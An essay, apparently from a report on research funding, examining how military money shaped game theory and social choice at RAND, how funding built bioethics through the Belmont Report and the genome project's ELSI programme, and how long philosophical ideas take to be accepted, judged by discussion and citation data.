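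One of these contracts grew out of a logistics problem. In 1947 George Dantzig, who was working out how the Air Force should schedule its training, supplies and maintenance, asked von Neumann for help. Von Neumann saw that the problem had the same mathematical form as a two-person game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In the summer of 1948 the navy began paying the Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker and two students, Harold Kuhn and David Gale, to study the connection, and it supported the project until 1972.

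### Can a nation have preferences?

Kenneth Arrow was 26 when he arrived at RAND in the summer of 1948. In *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (Kelly 1987), he said he had just spent a discouraging year at the Cowles Commission, an economics institute in Chicago, "not doing much of anything". He was invited to RAND because his wife had once worked for a statistician who had since moved there.

RAND's theorists were applying game theory to the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union. The theory gives each player a utility function, a set of numbers representing how strongly the player prefers each outcome. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had derived these numbers from a single person's choices. The philosopher Olaf Helmer asked Arrow what the numbers could mean for a whole country. Arrow replied that economists had already dealt with this through the social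 welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's utilities into one measure for society. Helmer suggested he write up an explanation.

Arrow preferred to start from people's rankings of the options instead of numbers. The obvious way to combine rankings is to take a majority vote on each pair of options, but he already knew that this could fail. Suppose three voters rank three policies as follows:

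| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Bob | B | C | A |
| Carol | C | A | B |

Ann and Carol prefer policy A to B, Ann and Bob prefer B to C, and Bob and Carol prefer C to A. Each policy loses to another by two votes to one. No utility function can represent these majority preferences, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

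Arrow tried other rules, probably including one that many clubs use, in which each voter gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her third. If three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then B beats A by 7 points to 6. If those two voters instead rank them B, A, C, then A beats B by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

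He eventually proved that every rule has some such defect. In its usual modern form, his theorem concerns any finite number of voters, at least two, who rank at least three options. No rule for combining their rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent group ranking whatever the voters' rankings are. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
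- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- There is no dictator, a voter whose strict preferences always become the group's.

The main step in the proof shows that a voter who can decide the group's ranking of one pair of options can decide it for every pair. Suppose Ann can get A ranked above B even when everyone else disagrees. Suppose also that she ranks the options A, B, C, while all the others put B above both A and C. The group ranks A above B because of Ann's power, and B above C because everyone agrees, so to be consistent it must rank A above C. The others may rank A and C in any order, and the group's ranking of A and C can depend only on how voters rank those two options, so Ann also decides between A and C. Repeating the argument gives her power over every pair. The rest of the proof uses a pattern like the one in the table to show that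 some voter must be able to decide at least one pair.

Arrow showed a first version to Abraham Kaplan, another philosopher at RAND, about a week after he began. A couple of weeks later, he saw how to prove the stronger result. That work became his doctoral dissertation and then his book *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). Julian Blau published a correction to the proof in 1957, and Arrow revised the conditions.

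### The first prisoner's dilemma

In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an experiment at RAND to test the new idea of a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only her own. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth 1993) gives the payoffs, which the table lists in cents, with Row's first. The labels "cooperates" and "defects" are modern.

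| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Row defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Row and Column each earn more by defecting, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to defect, although both would earn more if they cooperated.

Two people played the game 100 times. Always defecting would have earned Row nothing and Column 50 cents, while always cooperating would have earned Row 50 cents and Column a dollar. Row actually earned 40 cents and Column 65 cents, which put their total slightly more than halfway between the joint earnings from those two strategies. Flood and Dresher concluded that people do not tend to choose equilibrium strategies and are more inclined to split the difference.

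Nash objected that 100 rounds between the same two people are really one long game, in which each can punish the other for defecting. He expected them mostly to cooperate and then turn on each other near the end. A story from the economist Barkley Rosser, reprinted by Econlib (2013), fits this. In it, one player, the economist Armen Alchian, was slow to return his opponent's offers of cooperation but eventually did, until cooperation broke down just before the end. Flood and Dresher printed Nash's comments but kept their own interpretation. One pair of players could not settle the matter, and later experiments had varied results. In the RAND paper *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Lave (1960) reported more cooperation than others had found and attributed the difference to experimental technique.

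The game had a much larger effect than the experiment. Tucker, who ran the navy's project at Princeton, gave the game a story about two prisoners. Each will get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither confesses than if both do. Philosophers soon connected the game with Thomas Hobbes's argument that rational people without a government would make one another miserable. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier used such games to argue that it can be rational to accept moral limits on pursuing one's own interests.

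### Ellsberg, Schelling and Lewis

Daniel Ellsberg was working at RAND when he published "Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms" in 1961. The paper challenged the statistician Leonard Savage's theory that a rational person acts as if she had given every event a probability. In one example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is, yet they would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

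No set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than black. The second implies that black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, and therefore that black is more likely than red. People seem to prefer bets with known odds, and Ellsberg doubted that this was irrational. He had begun thinking about such problems at Harvard, and John Maynard Keynes had discussed a similar choice between urns in 1921, so RAND deserves only part of the credit.

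The same is true of Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining. He published an important essay on it in 1956, while at Yale, and later spent a year at RAND before *The Strategy of Conflict* came out in 1960. Schelling pointed out that a bargainer can gain by limiting her own options. A union leader who has publicly promised to resign if she accepts less than a 5 per cent rise is in a stronger position, because the employer knows she can hardly give way.

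Schelling also studied how people coordinate without talking. In one problem that Roth describes, two people each write down a claim to part of $100. They get what they claimed if the claims add up to no more than $100, and nothing otherwise. Any pair of claims that adds up to exactly $100 is an equilibrium, so game theory gives no reason to choose one over another, but most people claim $50 because it stands out. The question was hypothetical and Schelling admitted his sample was unscientific, but the experiment is easy to repeat.

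David Lewis, now the most-cited author in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, used this idea in *Convention* (1969). His teacher W. V. O. Quine had doubted that language could rest on convention, because people would have needed a language to agree on the first conventions. Lewis replied that conventions do not require agreement. Roughly, a regular way of behaving, such as driving on the right, is a convention if nearly everyone follows it, expects others to, and wants to as long as the others do, and if another way would have worked too. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. People can arrive at a convention because it stands out, as $50 does, or because it worked last time.

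Lewis wrote the original version as a doctoral thesis at Harvard, so any military contribution was indirect. David Hume had already described something similar in the eighteenth century, using the example of two men who row a boat together without having promised to. But Schelling's games let Lewis say precisely what such people have in common.

### Philosophers on the payroll

RAND also employed several philosophers trained in logic, including Nicholas Rescher, who later proposed the law that important discoveries grow with the logarithm of effort. Rescher thinks RAND hired them because John Williams, the head of mathematics, greatly admired von Neumann, who had worked in logic (*Studies in 20th Century Philosophy*, 2005).

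Williams may have hoped that the logicians would help the game theorists, but Rescher says that only J. C. C. McKinsey really did. McKinsey explained game theory to everyone else and wrote a successful textbook. The others, also paid by the Air Force, turned to forecasting, war games or the defence of air bases. Helmer and Norman Dalkey, with Rescher's help, developed the Delphi method, in which experts make separate forecasts and then revise them after seeing what the others think. Rescher also helped to estimate the effects of a Soviet nuclear attack, which he and his colleagues thought would kill about a fifth of Americans. He recalls that his work had "precious little relation to logic". Helmer was so careful with company time that he and Rescher did their more theoretical work after hours.

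McKinsey had to leave in 1951 because he was openly homosexual and could not get a security clearance. He moved to Stanford and worked with two young philosophers there, Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes, but died by suicide a few years later. Davidson and Suppes went on to run experiments with the psychologist Sidney Siegel, apparently with money from the navy and the Ford Foundation.

Davidson, Suppes and Siegel wanted to measure how much people value things and how likely they think events are. It is hard to separate the two by observing choices alone, since someone may turn down a bet because she thinks she will lose or because she doesn't much want the prize. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had suggested a solution in the 1920s. If someone doesn't care whether she wins a prize when an event happens or when it doesn't, she must think the event has a probability of one half. Experimenters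 can then use bets on that event to measure how much she values different prizes, and use those values to measure the probabilities she gives other events. The three researchers made such an event by putting nonsense syllables on the faces of a die. Davidson later made a similar point about language, arguing that an interpreter has to work out what a speaker means and what she believes at the same time.

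### Would it have happened anyway?

Much of the groundwork predated military funding. Von Neumann proved the main theorem about two-person games in 1928, and his book with Morgenstern, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, appeared in 1944, before RAND existed. Rescher thinks the logicians' work on game theory would probably have happened without RAND, except perhaps for McKinsey's contribution. His opinion deserves some weight, because few people have an incentive to play down a project they worked on.

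Arrow also knew about majority cycles before he went to RAND. He had come across one while studying how shareholders with different expectations would vote on investments, and assumed, correctly, that somebody had already published it (the Marquis de Condorcet, in 1785). At Cowles he worked out that majority voting gives a consistent ranking, without cycles, if the options lie on a line, such as from left to right in politics, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. He put off writing this up for about a month and then found it in an article by Duncan Black, an economist working in Britain without any of this American money.

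Black's article suggests that somebody else would have found Arrow's theorem before long. But Arrow noticed that the result about options on a line needed no mathematics that Condorcet lacked, yet had apparently gone unnoticed for 150 years because nobody had asked the question. Arrow himself had most of what he needed for his theorem before 1948 but had done nothing with it because he regarded voting puzzles as a distraction from serious economics. Helmer's practical question made him see why the puzzles mattered. RAND (2017) credits conversations there with inspiring his dissertation, and his own account supports this.

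Military money also brought many people to the same subject at once. Economists had taken little interest in von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, and the historian Philip Mirowski argues that this led von Neumann to seek an audience in the armed forces. Kjeldsen reports that about half the papers in *Contributions to the Theory of Games*, a series of volumes from the 1950s, came from navy contracts and the rest from RAND. Tucker and his students had been pure mathematicians until the navy gave them a reason to study games. Kuhn and Tucker then extended the work to a wider class of problems out of purely mathematical interest, and the results later proved useful.

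Historians of physics also disagree about how much difference military funding made. As Hounshell explains, Paul Forman argued that it changed what physicists studied and what they found. Critics replied that nobody has shown what path research would otherwise have taken. Nobody can show that for game theory either. The money most plausibly brought several results forward by a few years to a decade or two, and helped turn scattered ideas into a subject people could make a career in.

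RAND had to pay for all its summer visitors because it could not have known which one would prove a famous theorem. The cost of Arrow's time alone therefore understates what RAND spent to get his result. Cowles paid him $3,200 a year, so three months of his time would have cost about $800.

### A narrower idea of reason

Several historians think this success harmed philosophy and the social sciences. In *Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy* (2003), S. M. Amadae argues that rational choice theory gave Western democracy an intellectual defence against communism, and treated citizens as people pursuing their own preferences, with little room for a shared public interest. Paul Erickson and five co-authors argue in *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013) that Cold War intellectuals increasingly thought of reason as following formal rules, and neglected judgment and reflection about goals. Mirowski's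 *Machine Dreams* (2002) makes the related complaint that military interest in computers led economists to picture people as information processors.

RAND's record partly supports these critics. Its first big study of bombing compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs to find the one that would do the most damage per dollar. The study assumed a single strike and ignored how little bomb material the United States had. Hounshell calls the study a debacle. RAND's researchers kept running into what they called the specification problem, the question of what to maximise. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson complains in *A Litany of Horrors* that most of RAND's analyses were formal and deductive, and seldom drew on research into real societies. He thinks this contributed to RAND's bad advice on Vietnam. California Curated's *Beyond the Beach* reports that Ellsberg called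 his RAND colleagues the smartest group he ever worked with, but added that intelligence is no guarantee of wisdom.

But the most famous results exposed problems in the theory that the armed forces were paying for. Arrow found that a group may have no consistent preferences, Flood and Dresher's players ignored the predicted equilibrium, and Ellsberg showed that sensible people break the rules of expected utility. The money may have narrowed what people studied, but they were still free to find faults in the theory.

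George Reisch makes a different charge in *How the Cold War Transformed Philosophy of Science* (2005). Many of the philosophers of science who fled Nazi Europe for America had wanted their work to serve social reform, but Reisch describes how they and their successors withdrew into technical questions in the 1950s. He puts much of the blame on anti-communist pressure, so his book is weaker evidence about what research money does. Universities were also hiring more technical philosophers for reasons of their own.

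A funder should be careful about treating RAND as typical, because people remember it for its successes. Its physicists also spent years designing a nuclear-powered aircraft that would probably have killed its own crew with radiation. Nobody seems to have counted how many of RAND's abstract papers led nowhere, or compared RAND with equally well-funded groups that people have forgotten.

Money may also do more for mathematical problems than for ethical ones. Arrow proved his theorem in about three weeks, and others could check the proof. Stanford was ready to offer him a job by the end of his interview day. Economists had to accept the theorem, but they still had to decide which of its conditions to give up. In 1955 John Harsanyi proposed a way of adding up people's welfare that avoids Arrow's result by using information about how much each person gains or loses. AIER, an American economics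 institute, points out that people would then have to agree on how to weigh one person's welfare against another's. Philosophers still disagree about how to make that comparison, or whether it is possible.

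## What did paying for ethics achieve in medicine and genetics?

Medical ethics is a fairer test of what money does for ethics than game theory is, because donors and governments paid people to work on the ethical questions themselves. In the 1960s, new machines forced doctors to make decisions their training did not cover. A ventilator could keep a patient's heart beating after her brain had stopped working, and hospitals had too few dialysis machines for everyone with kidney failure.

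Few academic philosophers took an interest. As a doctoral student at Harvard, Daniel Callahan complained that nobody there discussed what makes a good life. He recalled in an essay for The Hastings Center that one of his professors replied, "We don't do that kind of thing now." In 1969 Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded the centre, a research institute for what people soon called bioethics, on the second floor of Callahan's house near New York. Two years later Georgetown University opened the Kennedy Institute of Ethics with a grant from the Kennedy family's foundation.

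For years hardly anyone could make a career of bioethics. Bioethics Today's *A Tribute to Daniel Callahan 1930-2019* recalls that there were few jobs around 1980, and that Callahan periodically warned his staff that the money would run out within months. But a philosopher who spent 1984 at the Hastings Center later wrote that being affiliated with it was enough to get people offers from medical schools. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993), written for Congress, reported that about 20 American universities offered degrees in bioethics. Tens of thousands of people sat on committees that reviewed research or advised hospitals on difficult cases, though most presumably had other jobs.

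### The Belmont Report

Private institutes could study these questions but not make rules. In the late 1960s Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on creating a national body to examine new medical technologies, but the House of Representatives did not respond. In 1972 newspapers revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama. More than 400 of the roughly 600 men in the study had the disease, and the researchers denied them penicillin long after it became the preferred treatment. In July 1974 Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research and required it to identify the ethical principles that should govern research on people.

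The commission employed philosophers on its staff. Nagai, Nakazawa and Akabayashi (2022), in *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles*, describe how they worked with the commissioners. At a conference in February 1976, the theologian Karen Lebacqz proposed seven principles. Stephen Toulmin, the staff philosopher, suggested an eighth, the protection of the weak and powerless. Another commissioner, Joseph Brady, grouped them all under three headings. Toulmin wrote the first draft of the report, and his successor, Tom Beauchamp, revised the part on justice. The final version, which the government published in 1979, ties each principle to a practical requirement:

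| Principle | Rough meaning | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Let people decide for themselves, and protect those who can't | Informed consent |
| Beneficence | Do as much good and as little harm as possible | Assessment of risks and benefits |
| Justice | Share the burdens and benefits of research fairly | Fair selection of subjects |

The commissioners did not accept all of the philosophers' advice. Toulmin and Beauchamp urged them to define respect for persons as respect for autonomy, people's right to make their own choices. The commissioners refused, partly because the rules also had to protect children and others who could not choose for themselves.

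It is hard to say what the Belmont Report changed. The health department had published its basic rules in May 1974, before the commission existed, and Nagai and colleagues conclude that the report did not shape the core of the revised 1981 rules either. They do find a clear effect on gene therapy. In the mid-1980s a federal working group drew up seven questions for anyone proposing a trial. The questions follow the report's three principles and cover matters such as likely harm, consent and the fair choice of patients. Among the people who made the report, Toulmin thought it had influenced federal regulation, while Beauchamp thought it was meant only as a general moral framework.

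*What's the Use?* (Brian and Cook-Deegan, 2017) credits the commission with an "enormous practical impact", but that judgment covers all of the commission's reports together. Some of the other reports were much more specific, such as the 1977 report on children, which led to federal rules in 1983.

### Demand from regulators

The commission's least successful report suggests that the demand for rules mattered a great deal. The commission addressed Mondale's original worry about new technologies in a "special study", which it largely handed to a contractor. Brian and Cook-Deegan call the 568-page result barely coherent and say few people know it exists. Officials needed rules for research on children, but nobody had to act on a general survey of the future. Demand can't be the whole explanation, though, because a better survey might have found readers.

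A later presidential commission was most successful with a narrow question. When it published *Defining Death* in 1981, hospitals and courts needed a legal test for patients whose brains had stopped working. Brian and Cook-Deegan report that every state adopted a law modelled on *Defining Death*. The Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, which Congress created in 1985, achieved little because members of Congress deadlocked, largely over abortion. It took more than three years to start and then worked for about a year.

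Regulators also needed experts to consult. Beauchamp came to the commission from Georgetown, where the Kennedy Institute had opened three years before Congress acted. Because donors had paid for a handful of posts before the scandal broke, officials who wanted principles quickly could turn to people who had already thought about them. Without the scandal, the same posts might have had little effect on the rules.

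### Five per cent of the genome budget

The largest experiment in paying for ethics began as part of the Human Genome Project, the effort to map and read all human DNA. While introducing the project at a press conference in October 1988, James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, told a reporter that part of its budget would go to studying its effects on society. He had not consulted Congress. The resulting programme is known as ELSI, for "ethical, legal and social implications". According to *Adapt or perish?*, it made the National Institutes of Health (NIH) the world's largest public funder of bioethics research.

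*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the NIH initially set aside 3 per cent of its genome budget for this research and raised the share to 5 per cent in 1991. Congress made 5 per cent the legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, the NIH's partner in the Human Genome Project, set aside 3 per cent until it closed its own programme. Between 2018 and 2021, the NIH share was between 5.1 and 5.4 per cent.

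Funding grew along with the science. The NIH programme spent $1.57 million in 1990 and had awarded nearly $317 million by 2014, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute, which runs it (NHGRI, 2014). Adding about $20 million a year since then gives a total of a little over $500 million by 2023. The programme's 2023 budget was $23.5 million, enough to pay about 180 full-time researchers at $130,000 each, or a third of the estimated 530 in all of American ethics.

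Most of the money did not go to philosophers. NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) shows that 60 per cent of the 2023 budget paid for projects that researchers proposed themselves, 11 per cent for training and 22 per cent mainly for research centres and shared resources. The researchers include lawyers, doctors, sociologists and historians, and many of the projects are surveys or interviews. In its early years the programme paid for more conceptual work, on questions such as whether parents should be allowed to enhance their children's genes. A review in 2000 found very few philosophical, legal or economic analyses among its grants, and suggested that the standard NIH grant format was the cause.

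Juengst, the first head of the NIH programme, explains the problem in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996). Philosophers and historians mostly wanted to write books, which NIH scientists considered a quaint thing to fund, and the methods of philosophy and history sounded ridiculous when forced into a scientific grant application. The programme still accepts such work. But NHGRI, in *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026), asks for "rigorous and replicable approaches that yield objective findings", a description that fits surveys much better than moral arguments.

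### What came of it

The programme has been productive by the usual measures. It has funded over 600 projects in 35 years, according to NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026). Dolan and colleagues credit researchers in the field with thousands of articles and books, and the programme with training successive groups of specialists. These counts don't show how much bioethicists would have written without the programme, or which topics they would have chosen.

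The programme's clearest practical successes were in clinics. Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, who helped direct the programme from the 1990s, describe them in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*. In 1991 the programme asked for studies of how to offer tests for the cystic fibrosis gene. It funded seven and had the research teams meet regularly to compare results. In 1997 an NIH conference based its recommendations on their findings, and two medical societies then turned those recommendations into guidelines for doctors. A similar group on inherited cancers began with a call for proposals in 1994 and published influential advice within three years. In both cases doctors were about to start using a test, and professional bodies were ready to issue guidance.

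The programme's part in the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act is harder to judge. This 2008 law bars American employers and health insurers from discriminating against people because of their genes. Dolan and colleagues list the law among the "concrete policy outcomes" of the research. Boyer and McEwen say more cautiously that early conceptual work on discrimination laid a foundation for the law, and the NHGRI says only that such work "contributed momentum".

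The weakest of these claims is the most believable. Members of Congress had been introducing bills on the subject since the mid-1990s, and patients' groups and geneticists lobbied for them. Geneticists had their own reason to want the law, since people who feared losing their insurance might refuse to be tested or to take part in research. The sources also have an interest in the programme's reputation, since Boyer and McEwen helped run it and Dolan works at a centre it funds. Still, the programme helped put the issue before lawmakers. In the early 1990s its task force on insurance sent recommendations to the White House, which included them in President Clinton's unsuccessful health bill. A 1996 law then stopped insurers from treating a genetic risk as an existing illness.

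Critics thought this a poor return. One NIH official asked Watson in 1990 why he wanted to subsidise the "vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'". Others called it a welfare programme for underemployed philosophers. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired the programme's working group, recalled Watson saying he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". He may have been joking, but the programme was in a bad position to make policy. An outside evaluation in 1996 found the working group's mandate too broad for any single body and recommended a separate policy committee close to the health secretary.

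Money also could not guarantee finding the right experts quickly. The 1993 law mentioned gene patents, but Boyer and McEwen say the programme had no major influence on patent policy until some time after 2004, when it found a team that understood the science, law and economics. Research on patents then contributed to the evidence behind a 2013 Supreme Court decision that naturally occurring genes cannot be patented.

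### Biting the hand that feeds

Another worry was that ethicists would be too lenient towards a project that paid them. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a campaign group, refused to apply for grants for this reason. The programme also left out the large question of whether the Human Genome Project deserved its money. Juengst defends the omission, arguing that nobody should rely on a project to fund an independent judgment of its own value.

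Juengst thinks the grants left researchers reasonably free. Researchers chose their own topics, outside experts reviewed the applications, and several grantees later criticised the project's methods and assumptions. One geneticist told him it was the only federal science programme he had seen "that feeds the dogs that bite it". Juengst picked these examples of criticism himself, so they show only that criticism was possible. He also points out that researchers who failed to get a grant may have biases of their own. A better test would compare what funded and unfunded scholars concluded about the same questions, but nobody seems to have done that.

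Advisers had less freedom than grantees. In 1996 Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed the working group's plan for a book on genetics and behaviour, and Andrews resigned in protest. The remaining members left after the evaluation. Dolan and colleagues write that the groups that replaced it mostly advised on grants, and that the change could be seen either as silencing the working group or as moving policy work to better-placed committees. More recently the pressure has come from above the institute. In 2026 the institute's advisers wanted the NIH to explain more clearly how researchers could align their work with the administration's priorities, and to assure researchers that ethics research was still valued.

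Funders can also bias a field by choosing which topics to support, as philosophers feared the Templeton Foundation would. When asked whether the genome project would distort research in molecular biology, the geneticist Eric Lander replied that it was "much more likely to distort research in bioethics". Research on the ethics of rare genetic tests has received steady funding for 35 years, but no comparable programme exists for the ethics of nursing homes, for example.

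### Did medicine save the life of ethics?

Toulmin thought philosophers had gained more than doctors. His *How Medicine Saved the Life of Ethics* (1982) argued that for much of the twentieth century people had wanted insight into actual moral problems, but philosophers had offered them classifications of moral language. Public debate, meanwhile, was stuck between dogmatists who appealed to universal principles and relativists who thought morality was subjective. Medicine gave philosophers cases that somebody had to decide. *Medicine-Based Values?* (Wifstad, 2008) gives the example of two patients who need a treatment when there is only enough for one.

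Toulmin also developed a theory from his work for the commission. He noticed that the commissioners often agreed about what researchers should do in a particular case, even when they disagreed about the principles behind it. He and Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, later revived casuistry, an old method that starts from clear cases and extends the judgment to similar ones. Beauchamp started mainly from principles instead. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), he and James Childress proposed four for medicine: autonomy, beneficence, avoiding harm, and justice. Critics objected that the book gave no systematic way to decide between the principles when they conflict.

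Casuistry and the four principles were both useful, and they developed faster because institutes and commissions brought philosophers, doctors and lawyers together. But neither was wholly new. Casuistry had flourished in the sixteenth century, and the four principles owe a lot to W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several basic duties that can conflict. Developments outside medicine also helped revive practical ethics. In 1971 John Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* and Judith Jarvis Thomson published her defence of abortion, and many philosophers were already arguing about civil rights and the war in Vietnam.

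Much of the later growth of bioethics was in empirical research rather than theory. *An update on the "empirical turn" in bioethics* cites a count in which the share of medical ethics publications based on surveys, interviews and similar methods doubled, from 8 per cent in the early 1980s to 16 per cent in 2000–2005. A hospital can learn from such studies what patients want to know about their test results, but not whether it has a duty to tell them.

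The definition of death, the Hastings Center's first major project, is perhaps the best example of how widely an answer can be used before people agree on it. The states wrote a definition into law, and doctors have relied on it for decades when they switch off ventilators or remove organs for transplant. Yet when the Center turned fifty, Callahan wrote that old questions about brain death remained and new ones had appeared.

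## How long does a philosophical idea take to be accepted and used?

An idea can come into use well before philosophers agree on it, as the legal definition of death shows. The time it takes philosophers to accept an idea (the acceptance lag) therefore needs to be measured separately from the time it takes other people to use it (the uptake lag).

### When philosophers discuss an idea

Eric Schwitzgebel tracks philosophers' attention with what he calls discussion arcs. He searches for a term in the titles, abstracts and keywords of articles in the Philosopher's Index, a database of philosophical publications, and counts the results for each five-year period since 1940. To allow for the growth of the field, he divides each count by the number of articles that contain at least one of nine common words, such as "mind", "ethics" or "logic".

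The early figures are unreliable because there were so few articles. Schwitzgebel's *Discussion Arcs for Topics and Philosophers* (2026) reports a comparison group of 457 articles for the early 1940s and 33,552 for 2016–2020. One extra article therefore changes the result by about 0.2 percentage points in the first period and 0.003 in the second.

He can draw the same curve for a philosopher's name. In 2010 Schwitzgebel found that philosophers' work tended to get the most discussion when they were about 55 to 70 years old. In *Age and Fame in Philosophy* (2026) he looked at 25 philosophers born between 1900 and 1945, all highly cited in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, and put the average peak between the early fifties and the late sixties. The peak often came a couple of decades after a philosopher's most influential work, though some came much sooner:

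| Work | Published | Peak discussion of the author or idea | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. J. Ayer, *Language, Truth and Logic* | 1936 | late 1950s | about 20 years |
| Karl Popper, *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* | 1959 (in English) | late 1970s | about 20 years |
| Thomas Kuhn, *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* | 1962 | late 1970s | 15 to 20 years |
| Robert Nozick, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* | 1974 | later 1970s | 5 years or less |
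| Hilary Putnam's "Twin Earth" thought experiment | 1975 | 1990s | 15 to 25 years |

Only the Twin Earth row tracks a single idea, that of an imaginary planet where the liquid people call "water" has a different chemical make-up from ours. The other rows track authors, who kept publishing, so later books may have delayed their peaks. The gaps also depend heavily on the starting date. Popper's book first came out in German in the 1930s, and counting from then would make his gap more than forty years.

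Another way to estimate the lag is to compare the age at which philosophers are most discussed with the age at which they write their best-known work. Schwitzgebel first put the age of best-known work at 38, using the readings for one of his courses. He largely retracted that estimate in 2010, when a larger, more systematic sample gave an average of 44. His *55-Year-Old Philosophers vs. 55-Year-Old Scientists* (2010) found that philosophers had written their most influential works in their thirties, forties and fifties in roughly equal numbers, whereas Nobel laureates in science had mostly done their prizewinning work in their thirties.

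If a typical peak comes at 60 and the average is 44, the gap is about 16 years. That agrees with most of the table, but the two ages come from different groups of philosophers. Those in the 2010 sample were all born before 1920, some of them centuries before, while nearly half of those in the 2026 sample were born after 1927.

A peak in discussion is also an imperfect sign of acceptance. An idea can be widely known years before its peak, and much of the discussion may consist of objections. When discussion declines, philosophers may have accepted the idea, rejected it or lost interest. A completely successful idea could even look forgotten because, as *How Old Philosophers Are When Their Influence Peaks?* (Daily Nous, 2026) points out, some ideas become so familiar that people stop attaching a name to them.

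### Early and late citations

Citations can be counted for a single article, so they avoid some of these problems. Daily Nous' *Most Cited Recent Philosophy Articles, Year by Year* (2025) reproduces the philosopher Brian Weatherson's list of the most-cited article less than ten years old for each year from 1974 to 2022. One reader observed that the articles listed were typically eight to ten years old and concluded that philosophers "still move kind of slow". But the list's rules almost guarantee that result, because the oldest eligible articles have had the most time to collect citations.

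Weatherson (2024), in *A Break in the Citation Patterns*, compared articles' early and later citations in 100 philosophy journals. From the articles published between 2000 and 2004, he listed the fifteen that had received the most citations by the end of 2009 and the fifteen that received the most in 2018–2022. Seven articles appeared on both lists. When he repeated this for other periods, the overlap was often five to seven.

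More than half of the articles that philosophers cite most after twenty years were not among the most cited in their first decade. Sally Haslanger's "Gender and Race" (2000), for example, did not make the early list, where the lowest total was 39, so it had at most 39 citations by the end of 2009. In 2018–2022 it had 182, the second highest total on the later list, but a funder who judged its grants after nine years would have overlooked it.

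Early citations predicted lasting influence even less well in the mid-1980s. Of the fifteen articles from 1984–1988 that philosophers cited most by 1993, only three were among the fifteen they cited most in 2018–2022. All three were about ethics. Peter Railton wrote two of them and Annette Baier wrote the other. Weatherson suggests that many of the popular articles then made small improvements to existing debates, especially about how the mind depends on the physical world, and that philosophers later had little reason to cite them.

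The most successful articles can also keep gaining readers for decades. In the blog post *Over Time, Citations Get More Uneven*, Weatherson looked at everything *The Journal of Philosophy* published in 1976. The ten most-cited articles received 72 per cent of their citations after 1995, compared with 47 per cent for the rest. This exaggerates the difference a little, because he chose the ten by their total citations over forty years, which favours articles that did well late. The database also covers more journals now than it used to.

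Late citations probably mean more in philosophy than in some other subjects. Knobe (2025), in *How People Cite Old Papers in Philosophy vs. Psychology*, explains that philosophers expect one another to read a decades-old paper carefully before citing it, while psychologists commonly cite such papers without having read them. But a reference list of mostly old papers can mean either that philosophers were slow to notice good work or that they noticed it at once and kept using it. Petrovich (2018), in *Reply to Wray*, argues that more research is needed on what the ageing of a field's literature shows about that field.

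### Waiting for the old guard

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth is accepted because its opponents eventually die and a younger generation grows up with it. If philosophy works this way, how long an idea takes to be accepted depends partly on how long leading philosophers live, which money can do little to change.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of Planck's idea. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They used a computer program to identify each scientist's small field by finding articles on closely related subjects. They then compared these fields after the deaths with similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive. For example, if publications rose by 10 per cent in the first group and 2 per cent in the second,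 they would attribute the extra 8 percentage points to the deaths.

After the scientists died, their collaborators published fewer articles and other people published more. In an earlier version of the study by Azoulay and colleagues, the increase averaged 8.6 per cent. Most of the newcomers came from other fields and drew on different literature, and their articles were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist on her own subject, not because she controlled grants or journals. However, fewer outsiders arrived after a death if the scientist's former collaborators could limit access to money and journals.

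This is good evidence that famous scientists can hold back new approaches, since the date of a scientist's death is mostly unrelated to how promising her field is. It does not show that her old opponents or allies changed their minds. Earlier studies found little support for the belief that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than beginners.

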